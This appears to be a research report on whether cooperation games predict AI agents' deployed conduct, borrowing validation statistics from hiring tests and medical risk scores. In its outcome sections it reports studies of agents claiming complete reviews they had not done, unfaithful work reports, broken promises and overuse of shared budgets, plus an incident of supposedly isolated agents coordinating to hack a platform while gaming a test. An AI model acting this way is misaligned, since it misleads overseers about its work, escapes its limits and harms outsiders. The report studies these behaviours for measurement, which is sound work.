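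Game 4 also closely resembles the outcome. An assistant with a bucket stood at the laboratory door and asked participants the same question on behalf of a similar charity. A correlation of 0.65 is high for human behaviour, but it may mostly reflect people doing the same thing twice within a few days.

The changes did not improve predictions of interest in volunteering. This makes sense, because the researchers had designed them to imitate a request for cash, and volunteering takes time instead. Among 366 people, the correlation between donating on the street and showing interest in volunteering was only 0.02, so even knowing exactly how much someone had donated would not have helped to predict their interest in volunteering. Levitt and List cite a similar result from 1928, when Hartshorne and May found that people who cheat in one situation are not the ones who cheat in another.

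Part of the inconsistency may be noise, since a person who walks past a collector one day might have stopped on another. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez recorded people's everyday helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but their correlation with behaviour rose substantially when the researchers combined many acts. A context-free game may therefore be a reasonable measure of how someone behaves in general.

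### What carries over to AI agents

The noise in human scores is the problem that AI researchers can most easily reduce. Few people will play the same game more than a handful of times, but a researcher can run a model through it thousands of times. A standard formula shows how much this could help:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome).

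Suppose the underlying correlation is 0.5, the reliability of one play is 0.4 and the reliability of one outside act is 0.3. The observed correlation would then be 0.17, close to the human average. Repeating the game until its reliability is nearly 1 would raise the correlation to 0.27. To approach 0.5, the researcher would also have to average the outside behaviour over many occasions.

Repeating an identical prompt removes only the chance variation in a model's replies, not the effect of wording, so a researcher also needs to vary the prompts. More repetition won't help if the game measures the wrong thing, because even a perfectly reliable score is useless for predicting behaviour in deployment when the underlying correlation between the two is close to zero.

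The Barcelona results support testing agents in games that resemble their work, and finding out by experiment which features matter. Replacing the other participant with a charity didn't help, though it had looked like an obvious improvement. The feature that did matter was earned money, which has no direct equivalent for a model because models don't earn or own anything. The nearest equivalent might be a budget that belongs to the agent's user. A researcher could have purchasing agents play once for points and once with a user's budget, then check which version better predicts how well they keep agreements. A game tailored this way might still not predict whether the same agents share scarce computing time fairly.

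The human results may overstate how well games can predict the behaviour of AI agents, because a model can change much more than a person between the test and the outcome. The students who played the games had the same habits and memories when they later crossed the square. A model may play without instructions and then be deployed with a firm's prompt, tools and approval rules.

Games might be more useful for predicting the effects of a change than for comparing individuals. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2014) compared the effects of the same kinds of intervention in the lab and in the field. They found a rank correlation of 0.73, though they warn that selective comparisons may have distorted it. If something similar holds for AI agents, a developer could use games to choose between two sets of instructions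 for an agent, even if the scores did little to help choose between two models.

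## What do hiring tests and risk assessment require of a predictive measure?

Employers reject applicants because of test scores, and courts and hospitals use risk scores when they decide whom to detain or treat. People can lose a job or their freedom because of a misleading score, so regulators, psychologists and medical researchers have set out what evidence these scores need. Most of their rules have a counterpart for cooperation measures. Rules that rely on there being many separate people who change slowly fit less well, because a buyer of AI agents chooses among a few models, may run thousands of copies of one, and often gets a new version within months.

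### Rules for hiring tests

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, contain the most detailed rules and are part of the Code of Federal Regulations. If a hiring procedure puts people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a disadvantage, the employer must show that the procedure is valid, and can do so with any of three kinds of study. A content study shows that the test is a sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters for the job. A criterion-related study uses data to show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of people's work.

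Cooperation games need criterion-related evidence. No firm deploys an agent to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the game can't be defended as a sample of the work. The Guidelines require even a construct study to include criterion-related evidence that the measured characteristic matters on the job.

According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), a study of a hiring test should begin with a review of the job, normally a formal job analysis. The employer then chooses outcomes that represent important work and studies people who resemble the usual candidates. The correlation between test scores and those outcomes should normally be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 25 unrelated AI models, that would take a correlation of about 0.40. An employer that picks the best of many scoring rules should also check that rule on people whose data it didn't use to make the choice.

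The Guidelines may not last much longer. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers concluded that the validation requirements are unlawful. OPM has since removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, though federal agencies must still base their hiring procedures on job analysis. The EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. This dispute is about what the law may demand of employers and doesn't affect the statistics. But the lawyers also object to the burden, counting 34 "essential" pieces of documentation for a criterion-related study. If AI developers had to supply that much for every new version, they might not finish before the next one came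 out.

Psychologists have professional standards that don't depend on the Guidelines. The official guidance of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) is *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018). It says that before starting a criterion-related study, researchers should check that they can get a suitable outcome measure, a representative sample and enough people to detect a realistic correlation. The Principles follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American associations for education, psychology and measurement publish together. Under the Standards, validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, so no test is valid in general. A developer who called a cooperation score "validated" would have to specify the agents, the work and the decision. Researchers who adjust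 a correlation statistically should also report the unadjusted figure and how they adjusted it.

The table applies the main requirements to AI agents.

| Requirement in hiring | Counterpart for AI agents | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the job | Describe the agent's tasks, tools, instructions and counterparties | One model may do thousands of different jobs at once |
| Measure relevant outcomes reliably, without letting the test scores influence them | Record conduct such as agreements kept, using assessors who haven't seen the scores | Approval software may decide the outcome instead of the agent |
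| Study people like the candidates | Study agents like those a buyer would consider | There are few candidates, and several may run on the same model |
| Check the scoring rule on new people | Check it on models and firms that played no part in building it | A new version may be a close relative of the models already studied |

### What noise does to a correlation

The formula for how much noise weakens a correlation, already applied to the human studies, goes back to Spearman in 1904. To derive it, write the observed score as X = T + e, where T is the average over endless repetitions and e is chance error. Write the observed outcome in the same way as Y = O + f. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and O, they add nothing to the covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, O). They do increase the spread of X and Y. Reliability is the share of the variance that isn't error, so the standard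 deviation of T is that of X multiplied by √(reliability of X), and likewise for O and Y. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

A researcher can estimate the true correlation by correcting for noise in both the test score and the outcome, but for a hiring decision it makes sense to correct only for noise in the outcome. An employer wants to predict how people really perform, but has to choose between applicants using their noisy scores. Correcting for the noise in those scores would therefore make the test look more useful than it is. The same applies to a firm choosing between agents.

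The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate it uses. Hiring researchers often assume a reliability of 0.52 for the outcome, which would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.25/√0.52 = 0.35. If the reliability were actually 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.28. SIOP published a summary of recent work that warns against such rules of thumb and recommends using reliability estimates for the specific outcome.

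AI researchers can often avoid the correction by averaging over many comparable events, which a supervisor rarely has for one employee. If one event has reliability ρ, the average of k comparable events has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For example, if a single agreement measures an agent's conduct with a reliability of 0.05, the average over 100 agreements has a reliability of 0.84. With a true correlation of 0.5 and a noise-free score, the observed correlation would be 0.11 for single agreements and 0.46 for averages of 100.

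But the derivation assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome, and AI studies can easily violate this. If one language model grades both the game transcripts and the deployment logs, and it favours polite agents, then politeness raises both the score and the measured outcome. The observed correlation could then be too high, and correcting it for unreliability would raise it further.

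### What selection does to a correlation

An employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. If it hired high scorers, their scores lie close together, which makes it hard to see whether higher scores go with better work. This problem, called range restriction, also affects firms deploying AI agents, because they have no outcomes for the models they turned down.

The standard correction for direct range restriction, where the employer selected on the test itself, assumes that one straight line relates score to outcome in the whole pool, with the same scatter around it everywhere. Selecting on the score then changes the spread of the scores but not the line or the scatter. Let r be the correlation among those selected, and let U be the standard deviation of scores in the whole pool divided by that among those selected. Measure the outcome in units of its standard deviation among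 those selected. The variance in the outcome that the line explains is then r², and the scatter is 1 − r². In the whole pool, scores are U times as spread out, so the explained variance is r²U² while the scatter stays at 1 − r². The correlation is the square root of the explained share:

r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

Suppose cooperation scores have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points among all the agents a firm considered and 12 among those it deployed, so U = 18/12 = 1.5. If the correlation between scores and agreements kept is 0.25 among the deployed agents, the numerator is 0.375 and the denominator is √(1 + 0.0625 × 1.25) = 1.04. The corrected correlation is about 0.36.

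The correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. If the 0.25 came from 25 unrelated agents, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.59. Applying the formula to both ends gives −0.24 to 0.74, so the firm still wouldn't know whether the games predict anything.

The formula also assumes that the straight line holds for agents nobody has observed at work. That may be a poor assumption for cooperation, which can help up to a point and then hurt. If cooperation starts to hurt above a score of 60%, a firm that deploys only agents scoring between 30% and 60% will see a clear upward line, and the formula will wrongly extend that line to agents scoring above 60%.

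### How hiring researchers overcorrected

For decades, researchers who pooled studies of hiring tests routinely corrected for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that these corrections were often far too large, and included themselves among those who had used and taught the faulty methods.

The mistake came from treating two kinds of study alike. In a predictive study, applicants take the test, and researchers later measure the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, current employees take the test, so researchers usually have no applicant scores and can't calculate U. People pooling the studies applied the average U from the predictive studies to every study, although about 80% were concurrent.

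But the employees in a concurrent study nearly always got their jobs through some other method, such as an interview. This narrows the range of their scores on the new test only to the extent that the two methods pick the same people. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of scores falls from 1 to 0.60, so U is 1.67. If it hires the top half on a method that correlates 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to about 0.92, so U is about 1.09. They found no correlation above about 0.5 between different types of hiring method. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 gives 0.40 with the first U and about 0.27 with the second, so using the first when the second applies would inflate the estimate by almost 50%.

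The table compares the estimates Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998 with the 2022 figures. The last column shows the level that validity should exceed in about nine out of ten settings, according to the 2022 estimates.

| Method | 1998 | 2022 | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
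| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Some of the changes come from newer data rather than from the corrections. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a still lower figure of 0.23 for cognitive ability, less than half the 1998 estimate. It also reports that practitioners were relieved, because many had never reproduced the older, higher values in their own firms. This evidence is only anecdotal, but the practitioners had little reason to want lower numbers.

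Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object to the advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected whatever the test. Two large older reviews found about the same observed validity in concurrent and predictive studies, and they take this as a sign that range restriction is similar in both. Restriction also differs by test. For cognitive ability, the spread of scores among employees is typically about 70% of that among applicants, and correcting for this would raise a correlation of 0.25 to 0.35. When the spread among applicants is unknown, they would estimate it from national data on applicants, reduced somewhat because applicants for one job are more alike than applicants in general.

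Sackett and colleagues answer this kind of objection with their "principle of conservative estimation", which says that it is better not to correct for restriction without a sound basis for estimating it. They accept the correction formula and agree that restriction can be large if the old and new methods are variants of the same test. Oh and colleagues are right that missing information about restriction doesn't make it zero. But their evidence from the older reviews is indirect, because predictive and concurrent studies could show similar correlations for other reasons, such as applicants trying harder on a test than employees do. The dispute is hard to settle because the applicants' scores no longer exist or never did.

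AI researchers are better off because, as long as the underlying models are still available, they can run the games on the agents a firm rejected and calculate U directly. They can also check how strongly the scores correlate with what the firm selected on, such as capability or price. Only the developer can test models it has withdrawn or never released, and it may have held some of them back because they behaved badly.

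The revised ranking also matters for designing cooperation measures because, as Sackett and colleagues point out, the methods at the top are specific to the job, while general measures of ability and personality do worse. A general cooperation game is more like a general personality test than a work sample. Even small changes toward the specific seem to help. Personality questionnaires that ask how people behave at work have an estimated validity of 0.23 for emotional stability and 0.21 for extraversion, compared with 0.09 and 0.11 for general questionnaires. Similarly, in the Barcelona experiments, a game predicted street donations much better once it resembled them more closely.

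### Ranking cases and getting the rates right

Hiring researchers mostly report correlations. People who assess the risk of violence or disease usually have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a released prisoner commits a violent offence, and they distinguish between two qualities of a forecast.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to the cases in which the outcome occurs. It is usually measured by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) reviewed violence risk assessments in 73 samples with 24,827 people and found a median AUC of about 0.72 for tools designed to predict violence. These tools rank people clearly better than chance, but in the typical sample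 only 41% of those rated as moderate or high risk went on to offend violently.

The AUC depends on the threshold researchers set for a good outcome. Suppose the six invented purchasing agents from the start of the report count as successful if they keep at least 80% of their agreements. The AUC is then 1, because all four successful agents have higher cooperation scores than the other two. If the threshold is 85%, the AUC is 0.8, because only agent E succeeds and it outscores four of the other five. A researcher who tried several thresholds and published only the best result would overstate how well the games predict outcomes.

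In violence research, each score normally belongs to a different person, but many AI agents can run on the same model and share its score. Suppose a researcher has logs of 10,000 agreements made by agents running on five models, with one cooperation score per model. A standard confidence interval for the AUC treats the 10,000 agreements as separate evidence and comes out very narrow, even though the AUC might change a lot if the researcher replaced one of the five models.

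The other quality of a forecast is calibration. Among deals with a predicted 10% chance of a broken agreement, about 10% should end in one. Medical researchers often compare the average forecast with the average outcome and check whether the forecasts are spread too widely. Suppose forecasts for a group of agents run from 2% to 40%, while the actual rates run from 8% to 20%. The forecasts may rank the agents perfectly and have about the right average, but they are too extreme at both ends. This often happens when someone fits a complicated rule to few cases, which is the usual situation with AI models.

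For AI agents, calibration is likely to fail sooner than discrimination. If a marketplace introduces a penalty for late delivery, every agent may break fewer agreements while their ranking stays the same. The researcher can keep the ranking and adjust the forecasts to the new average, as hospitals do when a disease becomes rarer. A new model version could change the ranking as well as the average, and adjusting the forecasts to the new average would not correct the ranking.

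### Testing a forecast somewhere else

A forecasting rule nearly always looks best on the data used to build it. In external validation, researchers apply the finished rule, without refitting it, to people from another place or a later time.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals were using. The developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Across more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, the AUC was 0.63. The system raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

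For a cooperation measure, a new setting can mean a different firm, different counterparties, a later period or models from another developer. A measure that predicts well in one of these settings may not do so in the others. Holding out some agreements at random is a weak test, because the same models appear in both parts of the data. Building the prediction rule on some developers' models and testing it on another's would be more convincing.

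Version changes make external validation both urgent and hard to finish. A hospital's patients this year are mostly similar to last year's, so a study that takes two years can still be useful when it appears. A new version of an AI model may cooperate far less than the one before, as OpenAI's small models did in Affonso's games, so a validation study of the earlier version would be of little use for predicting how an agent built on the later one will behave. The relationship between score and conduct might still hold, but to find out, researchers have to score each new version and follow it in deployment.

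### When the outcome is rare

Even a test that discriminates well can raise mostly false alarms if the outcome is rare. Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents trade on a marketplace and 100 of them (1%) regularly break agreements. The operator flags every agent with a cooperation score below a cut-off. This flags 80% of the agents that regularly break agreements (the test's sensitivity) and passes 90% of the others (its specificity).

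| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break agreements | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Keep agreements | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged agents, about 7.5%, really break agreements. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

sensitivity × base rate / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

With the same test and a base rate of 20%, two thirds of the flags would be correct. A researcher who tests a measure on a sample with equal numbers of good and bad agents will therefore find a high share of correct flags, but that share will fall in a marketplace where bad agents are rare.

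Whether 7.5% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged agent. If a person reviews its recent deals, the operator finds 80 of the 100 bad agents by checking about a tenth of all agents, which is worthwhile. If the operator bans every flagged agent, it wrongly bans about 12 for each one it bans correctly.

Doctors often deal with false alarms by ordering a second test. If a second test had the same accuracy and made independent errors, it would confirm 64 of the 80 bad agents and 99 of the 990 good ones, so 39% of the agents flagged twice would be bad. For AI agents, the second test has to be of a different kind, because rerunning the same games wouldn't produce independent errors. An agent that defects because it takes the game for a textbook exercise will probably do so again.

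The calculation also treats the agents as 10,000 separate cases. On a real marketplace they might run on a dozen models, and an operator that scores only the models would flag all the agents built on a failing model together. The 990 false alarms could then all be agents used by one developer's customers, because that developer's model plays games badly but trades honestly. If the test misses a flaw in a popular model, it could affect thousands of agents at once.

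A firm choosing a model, by contrast, has too few cases. With 20 models on its shortlist and the same 1% base rate, it can expect to reject two good models and has about a one-in-seven chance of catching a bad one. Closely observing how each model behaves in a trial is probably more useful to such a firm than applying a cut-off.

### What a study should report

A reader can judge all this only if the researchers describe what they did. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate medical prediction models, including those based on machine learning. Researchers should describe where their data came from, whom they included, how they measured the outcome, how they chose the sample size and what they did about missing data. They should also report the model's performance with confidence intervals and say whether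 a protocol, the data and the code are available. A study can follow the checklist and still be bad, but readers will have the information they need to tell.

Most items carry over to cooperation measures with small changes. For "whom they included," researchers would report the exact model version, its instructions and tools, and the dates of the games. They would also need to list the opponents, the wordings and how they handled unreadable replies, since each can change a score greatly. AI researchers also have to report which models are copies of one another and which come from the same family, an item that medical studies don't usually need.

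The reason data are missing matters. Patients drop out of medical studies because they move away or die, and researchers try to find out which. Similarly, an agent may disappear from the logs because its owner upgraded it, or because it broke an agreement and the owner switched it off. If researchers leave out agents with fewer than three months of records, they may remove the worst behaviour from the study, and the forecasts will then look safest for the models that owners switched off for breaking agreements.

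## Which real outcomes should a cooperation measure be tested against?

How useful a test looks depends on the outcome researchers compare it with. When the US Marine Corps compared riflemen's aptitude test scores with their practical skills, the scores correlated 0.51 with land navigation but only 0.13 with shooting, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). The shooting results were noisier, but after correcting for noise, the correlation with navigation was still roughly three times as high, at about 0.60 versus 0.19.

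"Cooperates in deployment" is at least as broad as "is a good rifleman". It could mean that an agent keeps its promises, leaves computing time for others or reports honestly to a partner. A game might predict one of these behaviors without predicting the others.

### Relevance, deficiency and contamination

Psychologists use the term "ultimate criterion" for everything an employer ultimately cares about. Nobody can observe all of it, so researchers use a measurable stand-in. *Evaluating Criterion*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, defines **criterion relevance** as the share of the variation in the ultimate criterion that the stand-in accounts for. Researchers can't calculate this share without observing the ultimate criterion, so they have to argue that the stand-in is relevant. For a purchasing agent, the share of agreements kept is clearly more relevant than the number of polite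 messages sent.

**Criterion deficiency** means that the outcome omits part of cooperation. For example, if the outcome is whether an agent keeps its written agreements, a purchasing agent could have a perfect record while routinely reserving a supplier's stock for weeks and canceling on the last permitted day.

**Criterion contamination** means that the outcome reflects something other than cooperation. For example, an agent may pay late because a bank's payment system fails. That kind of contamination mostly adds noise. The National Research Council points out that contamination does the most harm when the irrelevant factor is also related to the test. More capable models, for instance, may be better at following a long game and also make fewer clerical errors when paying invoices. They would then have both higher game scores and better payment records, even if willingness to cooperate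 affected neither.

### Six candidate outcomes

The table compares six outcomes that researchers could use. The last column is there because an outcome reveals a disposition only if the agent could have acted differently.

| Outcome | What researchers observe | How often it comes up | Who labels it | Could the agent have acted otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept commitments | Whether the agent did what it promised in time | With every agreement | Software for payments and deliveries; people or an AI judge for vaguer promises | Only if it was able both to keep the promise and to break it |
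| Restraint with a shared computing budget | Requests beyond the agent's share while others wait | Only when the budget runs short | Software, from usage logs | Only if it knew about the shortage and could postpone work |
| Honest reporting to a partner agent | Claims about finished work, compared with the log of actions | At every handover | Software for the actions, a judge for the claims | Usually, because it could admit what it hadn't done |
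| Disputes and reversals | Complaints, refunds and cancelled deals | Probably in a small share of deals | The partner, then whoever settles the dispute | Often unclear |
| Joint gain in negotiation | Both sides' gains as a share of the maximum possible | In every negotiation | A formula, if researchers know what the deal is worth to each side | Only if it could have found a better deal |
| Harm to outsiders | Losses to people or firms that took no part | Rarely, or people rarely notice | Investigators, sometimes much later | Only if it could have foreseen the harm |

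### Promises an agent could have broken

Suppose agents X and Y make 200 agreements each, and X breaks 10 while Y breaks 20. In 150 of X's deals, software released the payment automatically, so X could have defaulted in only 50 and did so in 10 of them, or 20%. Y could have defaulted in all 200 and did so in 10%. X's default rate is therefore half of Y's across all agreements, but twice Y's across the agreements each agent could have broken.

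In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games in which each player publicly announces a move and then chooses privately. The models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. For each announcement, the researchers also worked out who would gain or lose if the player broke it. Some departures hurt nobody. In one game, people enjoy a bar only if fewer than half of them go, so a player who has announced a visit may benefit everyone by staying at home. Labelling every broken promise as uncooperative would misclassify such cases.

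The 56.6% figure is also a poor guide to how often agents will break contracts. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke. The models also faced no penalty beyond the game's payoffs.

It makes sense to record broken promises separately from promises an agent could never have kept. For example, a chatbot may promise a reminder for tomorrow although it has no scheduler and won't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had no tools and no information about when they would run. Four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of their replies, compared with 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Counting these as broken promises would confuse missing tools with unwillingness, but they shouldn't be ignored, because a partner may rely on the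 promise. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of agent properties defines trustworthiness to include both keeping commitments, even when this leaves the agent worse off, and avoiding commitments the agent may not be able to keep.

A supplier can also release a buyer from an agreement, and then the buyer can no longer break it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them, while larger models dropped promises if anyone told them directly that they could. So the log has to show who the agent had an obligation to and who cancelled it.

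### Restraint and honest reports

Agents don't need to hold back while there is enough for everyone. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), groups of four agents from the same model family drew on a simulated energy reserve that refilled over time. The GPT, Gemini and Grok groups all preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand, but took too much when it couldn't. A firm that checked its agents' computing use only in quiet weeks might conclude that every model was equally restrained.

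Overuse can also be a capability problem. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) suggests that models often underestimate how much they have already used. Low use can also be wasteful, as *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found in a simulated processing service. A better outcome than total use is therefore how much an agent takes beyond its share after it has been told that the budget is short and others are waiting. Researchers need this figure for each agent. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents request time on one server with a fixed capacity. The total of their requests shows whether they overloaded the server, but not which agents asked for more than they needed.

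Honest reporting comes up much more often. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. Software checked the logs to see whether any text from each file had reached the agent. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. This figure ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so there are differences between models for a cooperation score to predict. The agents were also free to read the remaining files or say that they hadn't.

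These reports went to a user. When agents report to each other, one may also pass on another's false report in good faith. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can relay claims from its subagents without verifying them. A researcher would therefore have to trace a false claim back to the agent that first made it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) lists 56 cases in which an agent treated an edit it had really made, or an intermediate check, as proof that a feature worked, but only 13 in which it misstated what it had done. Not every false report is a lie, and the 56 cases may come from careless reasoning.

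It is harder to say how often false reports occur in real use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where agents and developers were at odds. Because this figure is a share of those episodes, it doesn't show what share of all reports were false. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which discusses the same sessions, notes that most episodes wasted effort and reduced trust but did no damage.

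### Disputes and the value of a deal

One advantage of disputes and refunds is that firms already record them and care about them. But whether a dispute arises depends heavily on the partner. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI agents pay one another for work. The paying agents recognised excellent and hopeless work but judged middling work poorly, and they underpaid 14% of the work that was objectively adequate. A good worker could therefore have many disputes because its employers misjudged it, and an exploitative agent might have none if its partners never notice or complain.

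Joint gain is closer to what cooperation games measure. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) divides the negotiators' joint gain by the largest gain they could have achieved, which is possible because the researchers decided what every item was worth to each player. Researchers rarely have that information for real deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded real goods without asking their owners to approve each trade, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in one week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. The prices alone aren't enough to determine whether another trade would have left both owners happier. Researchers would also have to ask the owners in advance what each item was worth to them.

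Market rules also affect joint gain. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) tested the same AI agents in different kinds of market. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gain in a call market, which collects all bids and offers before matching them, and about 32 percentage points less in one-to-one bargaining. If researchers compared one agent's results in a call market with another's in one-to-one bargaining, the difference would mostly reflect the market rules.

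### Why finishing the task is not enough

Task success is the easiest outcome to collect because most firms already track it, but by itself it is a weak criterion for cooperation. A purchasing agent might get a discount by promising a large repeat order that it never places. The firm would record the task as a success and would not record the supplier's loss.

Success also depends on ability and luck. An agent capable of a task can still fail it because the provider dropped one of its requests, as *HiveMind* (2026) points out. Ability is the more serious problem because it can raise both the game score and the success rate, as in the invoice example above.

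Sometimes success hardly varies between agents. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of agents reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, so reaching a deal couldn't separate good negotiators from bad ones. But only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other. The average deal wasted 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together.

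### When cooperation does harm

Two agents that set prices for rival shops could agree to keep prices high and stick to the agreement. They would score well on kept commitments and joint gain while their customers paid more. Smyth and colleagues mention a worse, real incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated to hack the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to game a test. Those agents would also count as cooperative if they were judged only by how well they worked together.

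Cooperation can also leave an agent's own user worse off. An agent that accepts every request from the other side has few disputes, but its user overpays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if an organisation tells its agents to use less of a shared resource, other organisations' agents will quickly take what they leave. The Cooperative AI Foundation explicitly makes no claim about which properties on its list are desirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it works.

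Researchers should record the results for the user, the partner and outsiders separately. The two sides' joint gain is €100 whether each gets €50 or one gets €95 and the other €5, and it is still €100 if the deal costs a third party €150. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) recommends using several criteria and warns against combining them with poorly chosen weights. In a simple average of six outcomes, hundreds of punctual payments could mask one rare but serious harm to outsiders.

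### Listing the expected outcomes in advance

Testing against more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a researcher compares three games with six outcomes, which gives 18 correlations. If none of the games predicted any outcome and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would still be 60%.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla drew experts' views on human games from three sources, to guard against analogies invented after the results were known. The first was a set of 52 papers in leading economics journals, 34 of which linked the games to settings outside the laboratory. They sorted these settings into 22 categories. They then used GPT-4o to search 433 papers from other journals in the same way. Finally, they surveyed 89 people from the mailing list of the Economic Science Association, a body for experimental economists. The survey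 also included two settings that should have little to do with the games, including saving for retirement, and respondents rated these lowest.

Expectations differed by game. When respondents named settings in their own words, 48% of answers for the dictator game concerned charity, and 23% of answers for the ultimatum game concerned negotiations. Answers for public goods games were spread across everyday social life, environmental policy, taxation and teamwork.

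The guide helps to interpret earlier results. In the London experiment, neither dictator games nor public goods games reliably predicted donations. This result counts more against dictator games, because specialists rank charity first among the 22 categories for dictator games and sixth for public goods games. The link between public goods games and Brazilian fishers' choice of nets looks less like a chance finding, since specialists rank environmental policy third for that game.

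The guide records beliefs, however, and the specialists could all be wrong. It also leaves out the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game that AI researchers use most. They would need a list of their own, compiled from people who study the games and people who operate agents. It might begin like this:

| Game | Should predict | Should not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Keeping agreements with a regular supplier | Accuracy in reading invoices |
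| Public goods game | Restraint when a shared computing budget runs short | Speed at finishing solo tasks |
| Game with public announcements | Honest handover reports to a partner agent | Number of tasks completed per day |

With one expected outcome per game, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 60% to 14%. A researcher can still report the other correlations, but only as ideas to test in the next study. The last column serves the same purpose as retirement saving in the survey. If the Prisoner's Dilemma score predicts invoice accuracy as well as it predicts kept agreements, the score probably reflects capability.

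### Separating the agent from its partner

An agent may keep few agreements because it is unreliable or because it deals with difficult partners. Researchers can separate the two by taking the earlier formula for an agent's conduct and putting the partner in place of the situation:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + g_ij + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of agreements that agent i keeps when dealing with partner j. The average μ, the agent's own tendency a_i and chance e_ij mean the same as before. The term b_j is the effect that partner j has on every agent that deals with it, and g_ij is any effect specific to that pairing. A cooperation score for agent i should predict a_i.

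In this invented example, agents built on three models make agreements with one another and with copies of themselves. Each row shows what percentage of its agreements one agent keeps.

| Agent | With P | With Q | With R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 88 | 81 | 88 |
| Q | 88 | 83 | 75 | 82 |
| R | 69 | 66 | 75 | 70 |
| Average | 84 | 79 | 77 | 80 |

The overall average is 80, so P's own tendency is 88 − 80 = +8, Q's is +2 and R's is −10. The partner effects, from the bottom row, are +4 for P, −1 for Q and −3 for R. When R deals with a copy of itself, these terms predict 80 − 10 − 3 = 67%. R keeps 75%, so the other 8 points come from the pairing, unless they are chance.

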